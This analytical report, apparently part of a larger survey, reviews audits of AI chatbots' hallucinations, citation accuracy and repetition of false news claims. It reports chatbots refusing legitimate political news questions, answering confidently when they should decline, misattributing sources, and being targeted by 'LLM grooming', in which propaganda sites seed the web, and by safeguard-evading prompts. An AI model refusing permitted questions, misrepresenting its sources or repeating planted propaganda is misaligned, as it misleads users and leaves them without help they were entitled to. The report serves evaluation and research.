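Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested the apps directly. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. In July and August 2025, they put five questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google product for working with a user's own sources. The questions ranged from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases. They asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except in ChatGPT, which accepted at most 100.

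| Product | How it handles documents | Responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Retrieves passages | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Gemini | Reads everything | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| NotebookLM | Retrieves passages and cites them | 2 of 15 (13%) |

(The paper's results section swaps the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini, but its method and its other totals fit only this version.)

The most common error was overinterpretation. The models described an article as "written for a general audience" without any evidence in the text, or presented a senator's opinion about TikTok as fact. Overinterpretation is hard to catch because a reader who checks the names and dates will find them correct. Invented names and numbers were less common, though several responses contained made-up quotations.

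Hagar and colleagues credit NotebookLM's citations for its lower rate. They may be right, but a gap this large between NotebookLM and the other two would arise by chance about one time in seven if all three were equally reliable. One person judged all 40 responses, and the researchers call their results directional. The study also doesn't show whether retrieval is better than reading everything, since ChatGPT and Gemini used different methods and had the same rate. Gemini's faulty responses did contain more hallucinations, averaging four each compared with 1.5 for ChatGPT's.

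The models in that study are more than a year old. Newer ones get most details right but still seldom produce flawless work from a large set of documents. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, which sets tasks that a law firm's partner might give a junior lawyer, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the grading criteria on average but met all of them in only 19.1% of the 1,235 tasks. A typical task has 56 criteria, so even a low failure rate leaves a few mistakes in most of the work. This test used the API and counts omissions as well as false statements, so its results aren't comparable with the hallucination rates for the 2025 apps.

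### App and API comparisons still to be done

None of the five studies that sent the same prompts to the app and the API turned code execution or file reading on or off separately. The gain of almost 44 points on Chartography is many times the average gap Wang and colleagues found with tools mostly off, which suggests that for some tasks the tools could matter far more than the rest of the app. But Anthropic tested with maximum reasoning effort, and an app that responds faster may not run code on a chart.

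To find out, researchers would need to give the app and the API the same charts and calculations, with code execution on and off in both, and record whether the model ran any code. For documents, they would also need to compare giving the model the full text with giving it retrieved passages. A tester can choose between these in the API, but in the app the company chooses, and the tester may be unable to see or change that choice.

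## Audits of citations in AI search

Most evidence about citations in chatbot apps comes from audits of the live products. An API test would be a poor substitute, because the API mostly cites different pages from the app. Some audits check only whether the chatbot named and linked the right source, while others check whether the cited pages support the answer.

### Tracing a news excerpt to its source

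In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools on a task that an ordinary search engine does easily. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) article *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported the results in March.

The researchers randomly chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and copied an excerpt from each article by hand. They asked every tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, which made 200 queries per tool and 1,600 in total. They used only excerpts that brought up the original article among the first three results when pasted into Google, so all the articles were easy to find.

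The researchers then checked by hand whether each response had the right article, publisher and address, and gave it one of six labels.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Correct | All three right |
| Correct but incomplete | Some right, the rest missing |
| Partially incorrect | Some right, some wrong |
| Completely incorrect | All three wrong or missing |
| Not provided | No information given |
| Crawler blocked | The publisher's website tells the tool's crawler (the program that collects pages) to stay out |

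Together, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and xAI's Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. The team ran each query only once and warns that a repeat would probably produce different responses. But with 200 queries per tool, chance would rarely move a rate by more than about seven points, which is too little to explain the gap between Perplexity and Grok 3.

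Some of these errors were milder than naming the wrong article. Grok 3 often identified the right article but gave a nonexistent URL for it, and 154 of its citations led to error pages. If each response had one link, at most 23% of Grok 3's responses could have been fully correct, even if it had identified every article.

The task may also have put the chatbots at a disadvantage, because Google received the excerpt word for word, while a chatbot normally writes its own search query. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that almost all the chatbots' search queries in real conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek had fewer than about 15 terms. A query that short leaves out most of a long excerpt and could miss the exact wording that leads Google to the article. This is only a possible explanation, because the Tow Center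 could see the responses but not the queries.

### Guessing, declining and refusing

Most of the tools guessed when they could have declined. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses, and never declined, so at least 119 of its wrong identifications showed no sign of uncertainty. The paid Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 got more answers right than the free Perplexity and Grok 2, but also more wrong, because they declined less often.

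Microsoft's Copilot declined more queries than it answered. It uses the same crawler as the Bing search engine, and none of the 20 publishers blocked that crawler, so lack of access doesn't explain the refusals. Gemini declined some queries whose excerpts seemed to be about politics, saying that it couldn't help with elections and political figures. The label "not provided" covers both refusals like these and abstentions, so it doesn't show which tools abstained when what they had found was inadequate.

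### Blocked crawlers and licensing deals

Chatbots that were allowed to crawl a publisher's pages did not always answer correctly. Ten of the 20 publishers allowed Gemini's crawler, but Gemini gave only one completely correct response in the test. Perplexity Pro, however, identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that blocked its crawler.

Perplexity Pro may not have read the blocked pages, since news articles often appear on several websites. For example, USA Today blocks ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a copy of a USA Today article on Yahoo News. When a chatbot cites a copy, the reader still gets the article, but the original publisher loses the visit and the credit.

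Licensing deals did not guarantee accurate citations either. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner has a deal with OpenAI, and gave no link for that one. Time, which has deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers that the tools identified most accurately. The test used only ten excerpts per publisher, so neither result is strong evidence about deals in general.

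A later audit by the British think tank IPPR counted which news outlets AI tools cite, but did not judge whether they were the right ones. IPPR put 100 news queries to four tools in October and November 2025 and analysed more than 2,500 links (Tobitt, 2026, *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*). On average, 34% of each tool's links to news publishers went to a single outlet. The BBC, which blocks AI crawlers, did not appear in ChatGPT or Gemini, but it accounted for 31% of publisher links on Perplexity. Perplexity says it respects such blocks but also works with outside companies that run their own crawlers.

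The Guardian has a licensing deal with OpenAI and was ChatGPT's most-cited news source, with 27% of publisher links. But its share in Gemini was higher, at 37%, so the OpenAI deal probably doesn't fully explain how often ChatGPT cites it.

The Tow Center asked the companies for comment, but only OpenAI and Microsoft replied, and neither addressed the specific findings. OpenAI said it had worked with partners to make citations more accurate and would keep improving its search results. Microsoft said it respects publishers' instructions to crawlers.

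### Journalists' ratings of news answers

The BBC tested a more ordinary use of chatbots, asking questions about the news. It collected answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in December 2024 and published the results in February 2025. Owen (2025) reported for Nieman Lab that the BBC opened its website to the four assistants for the test and told them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists who knew the topics then reviewed the answers.

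Advanced Television's *Study: Issues with over half the answers from AI assistants* (2025) reports significant problems in 51% of the assistants' answers. Of the answers that cited the BBC, 19% introduced factual errors. Of the quotations attributed to BBC articles, 13% had altered wording or did not appear in the article.

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, then ran a much larger study with 22 organisations in 18 countries and 14 languages. Their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025, covers answers collected from the same four assistants between 24 May and 10 June. This time the organisations used the free versions with default settings, because most people probably use those.

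All the organisations asked the same 30 core questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and some added questions of their own. The BBC and EBU chose the core questions from real audience searches and did not try to pick difficult ones. 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to the core questions and 353 answers to the added questions, without knowing which assistant had written them. They called a problem significant if it would materially affect the answer, for example a factual error that could mislead the reader.

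Forty-five percent of the answers to core questions had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had significant problems with accuracy. The table shows the results by assistant. The factual figures are calculated from the published counts and exclude errors in quotations. The last column covers only answers that contained a quotation.

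| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Facts | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% |

Gemini accounts for 57% of the significant sourcing problems. Excluding it lowers the share of answers with a significant sourcing problem from 31% to 18%, and the share with a significant problem of any kind from 45% to about 34%. But Gemini also had the lowest rate of significant factual errors, although it made more minor ones than any other assistant. Ranking the assistants by sourcing would therefore not have ranked them correctly by accuracy.

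### What counted as a sourcing problem

The 31% figure includes answers without any link to a specific page, so it is not the share of answers that misrepresented a source. Answers without such a link made up 42% of Gemini's responses and well over half of its sourcing failures.

The instructions may have caused another part of the problem. Each question began with a request like "Use NPR sources where possible", naming the broadcaster running the test. Gemini made sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to check in 54% of its answers, while no other assistant did so in more than 4%. Often, Gemini credited the broadcaster without linking to it. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini presented its answer as "according to CBC News", but none of its five links led to CBC.

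The BBC/EBU report suggests that Gemini may have followed the instruction only in its wording. If so, people who ask a question without that instruction would see fewer of these false attributions. However, the other three assistants received the same instruction and mostly avoided this error.

The report's examples show other ways a citation can fail. In late May 2025, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Francis was still pope, more than a month after his death, and cited Yle's Wikipedia entry. Copilot made the same mistake in Dutch, while also giving the date of Francis's death. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

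Answers about changing events had the most problems. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants sometimes combined articles from different days into one account, so search can introduce errors about recent events, where it should help most.

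### Refusals and changes between the two rounds

The assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first study. Gemini produced 12 of the 13 refusals in that first study, around the time it was declining political excerpts in the Tow Center's test. The drop may therefore come mostly from Google relaxing its rules on political topics. A companion BBC/EBU toolkit lists both refusing a legitimate news question and sounding over-confident as faults. Answering more questions reduces refusals but can lead to more over-confident answers.

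In the report's comparison of the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. That fall is too large to be chance, but the set-up had also changed. The first study used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, so switching to free ones may have hidden some of the improvement. Questions for the second study also had to be chosen further in advance, so fewer were about developing stories, which may have exaggerated the improvement. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance.

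The journalists' standards may also have differed. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, found significant problems in 53% of the answers it graded, and the BBC in 37%. Both tested the same assistants in English, with largely the same questions. The broadcasters' own sources and extra questions might explain part of this gap, but stricter grading by DW could explain much of it. All the raters also worked for organisations that want AI companies to credit them better, although hiding the assistants' names would have prevented them from favouring one company.

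ChatGPT's default model had changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5 by mid-October 2025, before the report came out, so the ChatGPT figures were for a version that new users no longer got.

Reuters asked the companies for comment on the study, and its story in The Express Tribune (2025) cites earlier statements. OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were trying to fix hallucinations, and Google had said it welcomed feedback on Gemini. Perplexity's website claimed 93.9% accuracy for one of its "Deep Research" modes, but the broadcasters tested its default mode.

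### A smaller repeat in Poland

In January 2026, the Polish readership research company PBC presented a repeat of the study in Polish, with 60 queries each for ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports significant problems in 46% of the answers, almost the same as the 45% in the international study. The rates of sourcing problems (27%) and accuracy problems (19%) also look very close to the earlier figures.

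The match is partly a coincidence. For sourcing, the Polish results give 38% for ChatGPT and 17% for Perplexity, but only the words "no sources" for Gemini. The overall figure of 27% appears to be the average of the ChatGPT and Perplexity figures alone. The international study counted a missing source as a significant problem. If PBC had done the same, Gemini's rate would presumably have been close to 100% and the average about 52%.

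The results for individual assistants also differed. ChatGPT had a significant problem in 55% of its Polish answers, compared with 36% in the international study, and PBC left out Copilot. The repeat still supports the broader finding that such problems are common across languages. It also suggests that the topic affects how often they occur, since 33% of answers on topics from national newspapers had a significant problem, compared with 60% on topics from specialist magazines.

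The EBU was still quoting its October 2025 figures at a United Nations event in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). This suggests it had no newer results of its own.

### Citation precision and recall

The broadcasters' journalists gave each answer a single rating for sourcing. Other audits check every statement against the pages it cites and calculate two rates. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of statements fully supported by their citations.

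In this invented example, a chatbot writes four sentences about a museum and lists three web pages, A, B and C.

| Sentence | Page cited | Pages that support it |
|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1902. | A | A and B |
| It has 40,000 objects. | B | B and C |
| Entry is free on Sundays. | C | A |
| It is the oldest museum in the region. | None | None |

Two of the three citations support their sentence, so precision is 67%. Two of the four sentences have a citation that supports them, so recall is 50%. A chatbot could get perfect precision by citing a page only for its safest sentence, but its recall would then be low.

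Neither rate measures accuracy. In both, the third sentence counts the same as any other sentence with a bad citation, although the chatbot had found a page that supports it and linked to a different page instead.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people check the answers of four early AI search engines in this way. On average, 74.5% of citations supported their statement (precision), ranging from 63.6% to 89.5% across the engines, and 51.5% of statements were fully supported (recall). The products have changed so much that these figures are mainly of historical interest, but later audits still use the same basic method.

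### Deep research tools

Several companies offer a deep research mode, in which the model searches many times and writes a long report with citations. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, audited five of these tools along with ordinary AI search. They used software to enter 303 questions on each tool's public website, because the APIs did not return every part of the answer they needed. Experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed 135 questions. The other 168 were about controversial issues and often assumed one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

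A language model split each answer into statements and compared every statement with the text of every listed source, including the sources that the statement didn't cite. This allowed the team to separate three kinds of result:

- Citation accuracy is the same as citation precision, or 67% in the museum example.
- The unsupported rate is the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports. In the example it is 25%, because only the last sentence lacks any support.
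- Thoroughness is the share of all possible correct citations that the answer actually gives. The museum pages offer five, and the chatbot gave two of them, or 40%.

The table shows results as of 27 August 2025.

| Tool | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements | Thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5, ordinary search | 31.4% | 58.9% | 17.9% |
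| You.com, deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 83.5% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 9.1% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 13.2% |
| Gemini, deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% | 27.1% |

(For Gemini's citation accuracy, the paper's text gives 40.3%.)

GPT-5 did far better in deep research mode than in ordinary search. Listing more sources did not by itself improve the citations. You.com listed an average of 57 sources per answer but did not cite two-thirds of them in the text.

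The highest unsupported rates are hard to believe. Perplexity's answers averaged about 30 statements and six citations, of which three or four were accurate. But the audit classed only about seven of the 30 statements as relevant to the question. If 97.5% of those were unsupported, there would be fewer than one supported relevant statement for every five answers, and nearly all the accurate citations would have to belong to statements classed as irrelevant. That seems unlikely, and the measures of citation accuracy and unsupported statements may be inconsistent.

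The model's judging was also imperfect. On 100 statements that people checked too, its verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.62, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement. The contrast between GPT-5's two modes is probably too large for judging errors to explain, but smaller differences between tools may be due to them.

### Newer measurements

The most recent measurement, from September 2026, also explains why citations fail. Amani and colleagues had both the pages that each search returned and the pages the chatbot cited. They used conversations that users had donated and also sent 1,000 prompts to the companies' models through the API. A language model split the answers into single claims and looked for support for each one, first in the citation right after it, then in the answer's other citations, and finally in pages that the search had returned but the chatbot hadn't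 cited.

The citation right after a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases, depending on the product. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, pages the answer never cited supported another 14% to 53% of claims. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any of these pages.

A reader who clicks the nearest link will thus often fail to confirm a claim even though the chatbot had found a page that supports it. For ChatGPT, claims supported only by an uncited page were nearly as accurate as those supported by the nearest citation, scoring 3.33 and 3.47 for factuality on a scale up to 5. Claims without any support scored 2.84. Low citation recall therefore partly reflects careless attribution, and claims that no retrieved page supports are the greater concern.

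The judge's decisions about support matched people's on 93% of a sample. However, Amani and colleagues used a different judge for each company, partly to keep the donated conversations private, so some of the differences between products may come from the judges.

Other recent results vary widely. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) cites an audit by Xu and colleagues that found insufficient support for about 11% of 98,020 claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research tool to 94% for Claude with search. It also describes a test based on questions from real use of Perplexity, in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. These tests use different questions and definitions, so the figures don't show whether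 citations are getting better or worse.

### Links that don't work and sources that aren't good

Invented web addresses seem to have become rarer. Most of Grok 3's links in the Tow Center test led to error pages, whereas Amani and colleagues, whose study included Grok, classed 1% to 2% of cited addresses as hallucinated. The tasks were very different, though, because the Tow Center asked for the address of one particular article. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports 3% to 13% for a range of commercial models and deep research tools.

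Even a small share of bad links can distort measurements of how often citations support a chatbot's statements. Auditors can't check a page they can't open, so many audits leave such citations out. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's links are invented and 80% of the rest support its statements. An audit that left out the invented links would report 80% support, but only 72% of all the citations would support the chatbot's statements.

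In *DeepTRACE*, about 15% of the URLs could not be opened, some because of paywalls. If the same share of citations from GPT-5's deep research mode could not be opened, and all of those counted as failures, its citation accuracy would fall from 79% to about 67%. That is a lower limit, since a paywalled page may well support the statement that cites it.

A citation can also support a chatbot's claim and still be too old to rely on. When the BBC asked whether to worry about bird flu, Copilot said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. The article existed, came from a respected publisher and was presumably correct at the time, and a check of citation precision might have approved it.

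According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark checks the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage in the source and the reliability of the source. Some audits check source reliability separately. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* cites work by Vykopal and colleagues in which 71.4% to 86.3% of cited sources were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic.

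### Does search cause these errors?

Audits show how a product behaved on particular dates, but most don't compare it with a version without search. Such a version would probably do much worse on news, since its training data ends before the events it is asked about.

SourceCheckup, an automated check of medical answers, included models without search. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu and colleagues (2024) generated questions from medical texts and asked models to answer in two or three sentences with links to sources. The system then split each answer into medical facts and checked whether the linked pages contained them. According to the summary in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a valid link did not ensure that the sources fully supported the answer, even when the model could retrieve pages.

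The comparison between models with and without search is imperfect because their instructions differed. The models without search had to give credible sources for every medical fact, while GPT-4 with Bing search only had to cite its sources. The looser instruction may have led it to cite fewer pages and leave more facts unsupported, which would make search look less useful than it was.

In HalluHard, the test by Fan and colleagues described earlier, the same models gave much better citations with search on than with it off. So the poor citations found in audits are no reason to think the models would cite better without search.

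Amani and colleagues also switched search off in their API experiment. The table shows factuality scores for the prompts on which each model had chosen to search, so the rows cover different sets of prompts.

| Model | Prompts it searched for, out of 1,000 | Factuality, search off | Factuality, search on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 2.81 | 3.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
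| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.30 | 3.81 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 2.50 | 3.13 |

Search clearly raised the scores of three of the models and slightly lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Claude's answers became somewhat more complete. Claude's score may have dropped because it searched for many prompts it could already answer well, but Grok searched almost as often and still improved. The judge's quality scores came within one point of human ratings in only 67% to 77% of cases, so Claude's drop of 0.12 points is weak evidence that search made its answers less accurate.

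## Audits of false news claims and election answers

Search raised accuracy in most of the controlled tests, but NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, blames it for making chatbots repeat more false claims. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, while non-responses fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard says chatbots with real-time search stopped declining to answer and began to rely on unreliable websites, some of them run by Russian propagandists.

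### How NewsGuard tests chatbots

Each round of the audit uses ten false claims about politics, health, international affairs or companies that are spreading online at the time. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, the testers write three prompts for each claim, so each chatbot gets 30 prompts. The "innocent user" prompt is a neutral question, the "leading prompt" asks for details as if the claim were true, and the "malign actor" prompt is meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round its safeguards.

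NewsGuard's analysts label a response a "debunk" if it refutes the claim and "misinformation" if it repeats the claim, even with a caveat urging caution. They label any other response a "non-response", which again mixes abstentions with refusals. NewsGuard counts non-responses as failures, so a chatbot that refused to write a fake news story would presumably be marked as failing.

Some observers have objected that the leading and malign prompts are designed to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* replies that people do use chatbots in these ways, including propagandists who want to produce false stories in bulk. That is a good reason to test such prompts, but because the audit includes them, 35% is not the error rate for ordinary questions about the news. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI companies data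 for preventing these errors.

### More false claims and more corrections

NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024) gives a debunk rate of 51%. By August 2025 the rate had risen to 65%, but the chatbots were also repeating more false claims. A subheading in NewsGuard's press release for the 2025 results reads "average fail rate doubles", but the broader fail rate, which includes non-responses, fell from 49% to 35%, according to the text further down.

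Whether the chatbots did better in 2024 or 2025 again depends on the penalty *p* for a wrong answer, which here means repeating a false claim. With one point for each debunk, they scored 51 − 18*p* in 2024 and 65 − 35*p* in 2025, so the 2025 score is higher only if *p* is below about 0.82. If repeating a falsehood does as much harm as correcting one does good, *p* is 1 and the more cautious chatbots of 2024 did better.

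More frequent answering explains only part of the rise in false claims. In August 2024, the chatbots answered 69% of the prompts and repeated the false claim on 18% of them, so 26% of their answers repeated it. At that rate, answering every prompt would have produced 26% false answers, not 35%. By this calculation, about 8 of the 17 points come from more answering and 9 from a higher error rate. If the higher error rate is applied first, more answering accounts for 11 points and the higher error rate for 6.

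However, the prompts that chatbots declined in 2024 may have been harder. If their other responses had stayed the same, the 31% of prompts they used to decline would have produced 17 percentage points of false claims and 14 of debunks, an error rate of 55%. That is high but plausible for difficult prompts, and it would mean that the whole rise in false claims came from chatbots answering prompts they used to decline. Nobody can check this prompt by prompt, because NewsGuard used different claims in the two rounds.

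### The monthly results

Choosing August for both years also makes a large difference. The table covers ten of NewsGuard's monthly reports and includes the share of answered prompts that received false answers, calculated from NewsGuard's figures.

| NewsGuard report | False | Non-response | Debunk | False among answered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
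| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% | 23% |
| October 2024 | 25% | 22% | 54% | 31% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 56% | 32% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% | 51% |
| March 2025 | 31% | 11% | 58% | 35% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

August 2024 tied for the lowest rate of false claims in the table. Comparing July 2024 with July 2025 would have shown the rate falling from 30% to 20%, with far fewer non-responses. The rate was highest in December 2024, when the chatbots still declined more than a fifth of the prompts.

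Between July and August 2025, the rate of false claims rose by 15 points, almost as much as in the whole year that NewsGuard highlighted. The arrival of web search is unlikely to explain this one-month rise, because in March NewsGuard was already describing several of the chatbots as having search. The number of chatbots fell from eleven to ten, but removing one chatbot can't move the average that far.

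The claims themselves are a more likely cause. All the chatbots get the same ten claims, so a single claim that fooled every chatbot with every prompt would add ten points to the monthly rate. For measuring a trend, the sample is closer to ten claims than to 300 responses. NewsGuard suggests that the chatbots did well in July 2025 because there was less breaking news, which gave fact-checkers time to publish corrections that the chatbots could find.

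NewsGuard has since moved to quarterly reports. In its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), eleven chatbots repeated false claims just over 28% of the time in January 2026. This rate is lower than in August 2025, but the difference is well within the usual monthly variation.

### Does web search explain the rise?

The results for individual chatbots don't fit the search explanation well. According to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*, Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024 but repeated 47% of them a year later. This was the steepest decline of any chatbot, and adding search can't have caused it because Perplexity was built around web search from the start. Euronews (2025) noted that NewsGuard's report did little to explain the decline.

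Anthropic launched search for Claude during that year, but Claude's rate of false claims stayed at 10%, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*. This is weaker evidence because users at first had to turn Claude's search on, and NewsGuard's published method doesn't mention search settings. The rate for Google's Gemini rose from 7% to 17%, but that is an increase from two responses to five out of 30.

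Companies also changed which topics their chatbots would discuss. Axios reports that in 2024, developers had trained most chatbots to decline most questions about news and politics. In June that year, Copilot and Gemini answered none of the voting questions in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave incorrect answers to questions about how to vote*, and Microsoft said it might redirect some election prompts to its search engine. The August 2024 audit took place less than three months before a US presidential election, so some of the 31% were probably refusals under rules like these, which a company can drop without adding search.

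In the controlled experiment by Xie and colleagues, search lowered abstention on unanswerable questions by only a few percentage points for most models. That makes it less likely that search alone cut non-responses from 31% to zero, though the experiment's questions were not about false news. Mistral, the French company behind Le Chat, also had problems without search. When asked about false claims concerning France, the company said they came from assistants both with and without web search, according to *Istraživanje pokazalo* from the Croatian news site tportal.

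Search contributed to some of the errors. In August 2025, NewsGuard asked whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The story was a Russian fabrication that imitated a Romanian news outlet and used a fake recording of Grosu's voice. Six of the ten chatbots presented it as fact, and several linked to the pro-Kremlin websites that had spread it. Without search, a chatbot might still have agreed with the leading question, but it couldn't have found those pages.

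NewsGuard has published no comparison of results with search on and off. Without search, a model would have no information about a false claim that first appeared that month, so it would probably repeat fewer of these claims and also debunk fewer.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026 by the American public radio network NPR, compares how chatbots and search engines handle false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. NPR and NewsGuard wrote one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 stories, and put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude, Grok and Meta AI, all with web access. They also entered the questions into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex.

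On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled, all six corrected the false premise. The chatbots also left false stories completely unchallenged less often than the search engines did.

That comparison used lenient rules for both search engines and chatbots. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically, and a chatbot failed only if nothing in its answer challenged the story. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI repeated a fake magazine report and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR called such answers "muddled," left them out of the comparison with search engines, and didn't count them as debunks.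 In NewsGuard's own audits, an answer like this could count as misinformation.

The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, and they left false stories unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but when Bing's summaries appeared, they usually failed to debunk the story. Both the summaries and the chatbots draw on web pages, so access to the web can't explain the difference between them. The model, the number of searches and the instructions for judging sources may all contribute.

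The chatbots may not have improved much since NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, even though NPR's three-quarters is higher than the 65% in that audit. NPR left out malign prompts and tested only the six most widely used chatbots. Five of those six had already averaged 71% debunks in August 2025, even with malign prompts. That average excludes Inflection's Pi and Perplexity, which had the highest error rates in the audit.

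Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links. Microsoft has since stopped Bing from showing an AI summary for the failed questions that NPR sent it. NPR would therefore find fewer errors in Bing's summaries if it repeated the test, even though this change does not make Bing better at identifying false stories.

### Planted propaganda or missing coverage

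The reason chatbots with search repeat propaganda is disputed. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), writing for NewsGuard, argue that a network of websites called Pravda floods the web with false stories so that chatbots will pick them up, a practice often called "LLM grooming". NewsGuard says that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, and that ten leading chatbots repeated its claims 33% of the time.

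*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025) argues that chatbots repeat propaganda mainly because reliable coverage is lacking. A data void is a topic on which a search finds few trustworthy pages, so a chatbot may have little except propaganda to work from.

An audit on 22 April 2025 tested the web versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok with 13 prompts, each run four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 responses. The chatbots supported a false claim in 21 responses (5%). They cited Pravda sites in 34 responses, but only four of those used the link to support a false claim.

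The 34 citations were not spread evenly over the prompts.

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Responses | Responses citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known false claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Obscure details found only in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

Pravda did not appear in answers about the well-known claims, as it should have if it had influenced the chatbots broadly. This supports the data-void explanation, but only three prompts tested such claims, and nearly all the citations came from Copilot. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 responses that supported false claims, although it rarely cited Pravda. Most of the false answers therefore can't be traced to Pravda through their citations.

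The choice of prompts explains at most part of the gap between 33% and 5%. Even if all 21 false responses had been answers to the five NewsGuard prompts, the rate for those prompts would have been 13%. Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard used prompts designed to evade safety filters and counted toward its 33% some responses that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own study tested four chatbots instead of ten, and it took place after NewsGuard had published its report, so the chatbots could have found NewsGuard's corrections.

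The two explanations overlap. In *Talking points*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) describes grooming as an attempt to exploit data voids, where propagandists don't need to outnumber outlets such as the BBC because those outlets haven't covered the story. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda works this way, because it translates pro-Kremlin articles in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, accepts both explanations, attributing some errors to stories that have spread widely through fringe outlets and others to direct attempts to corrupt the models.

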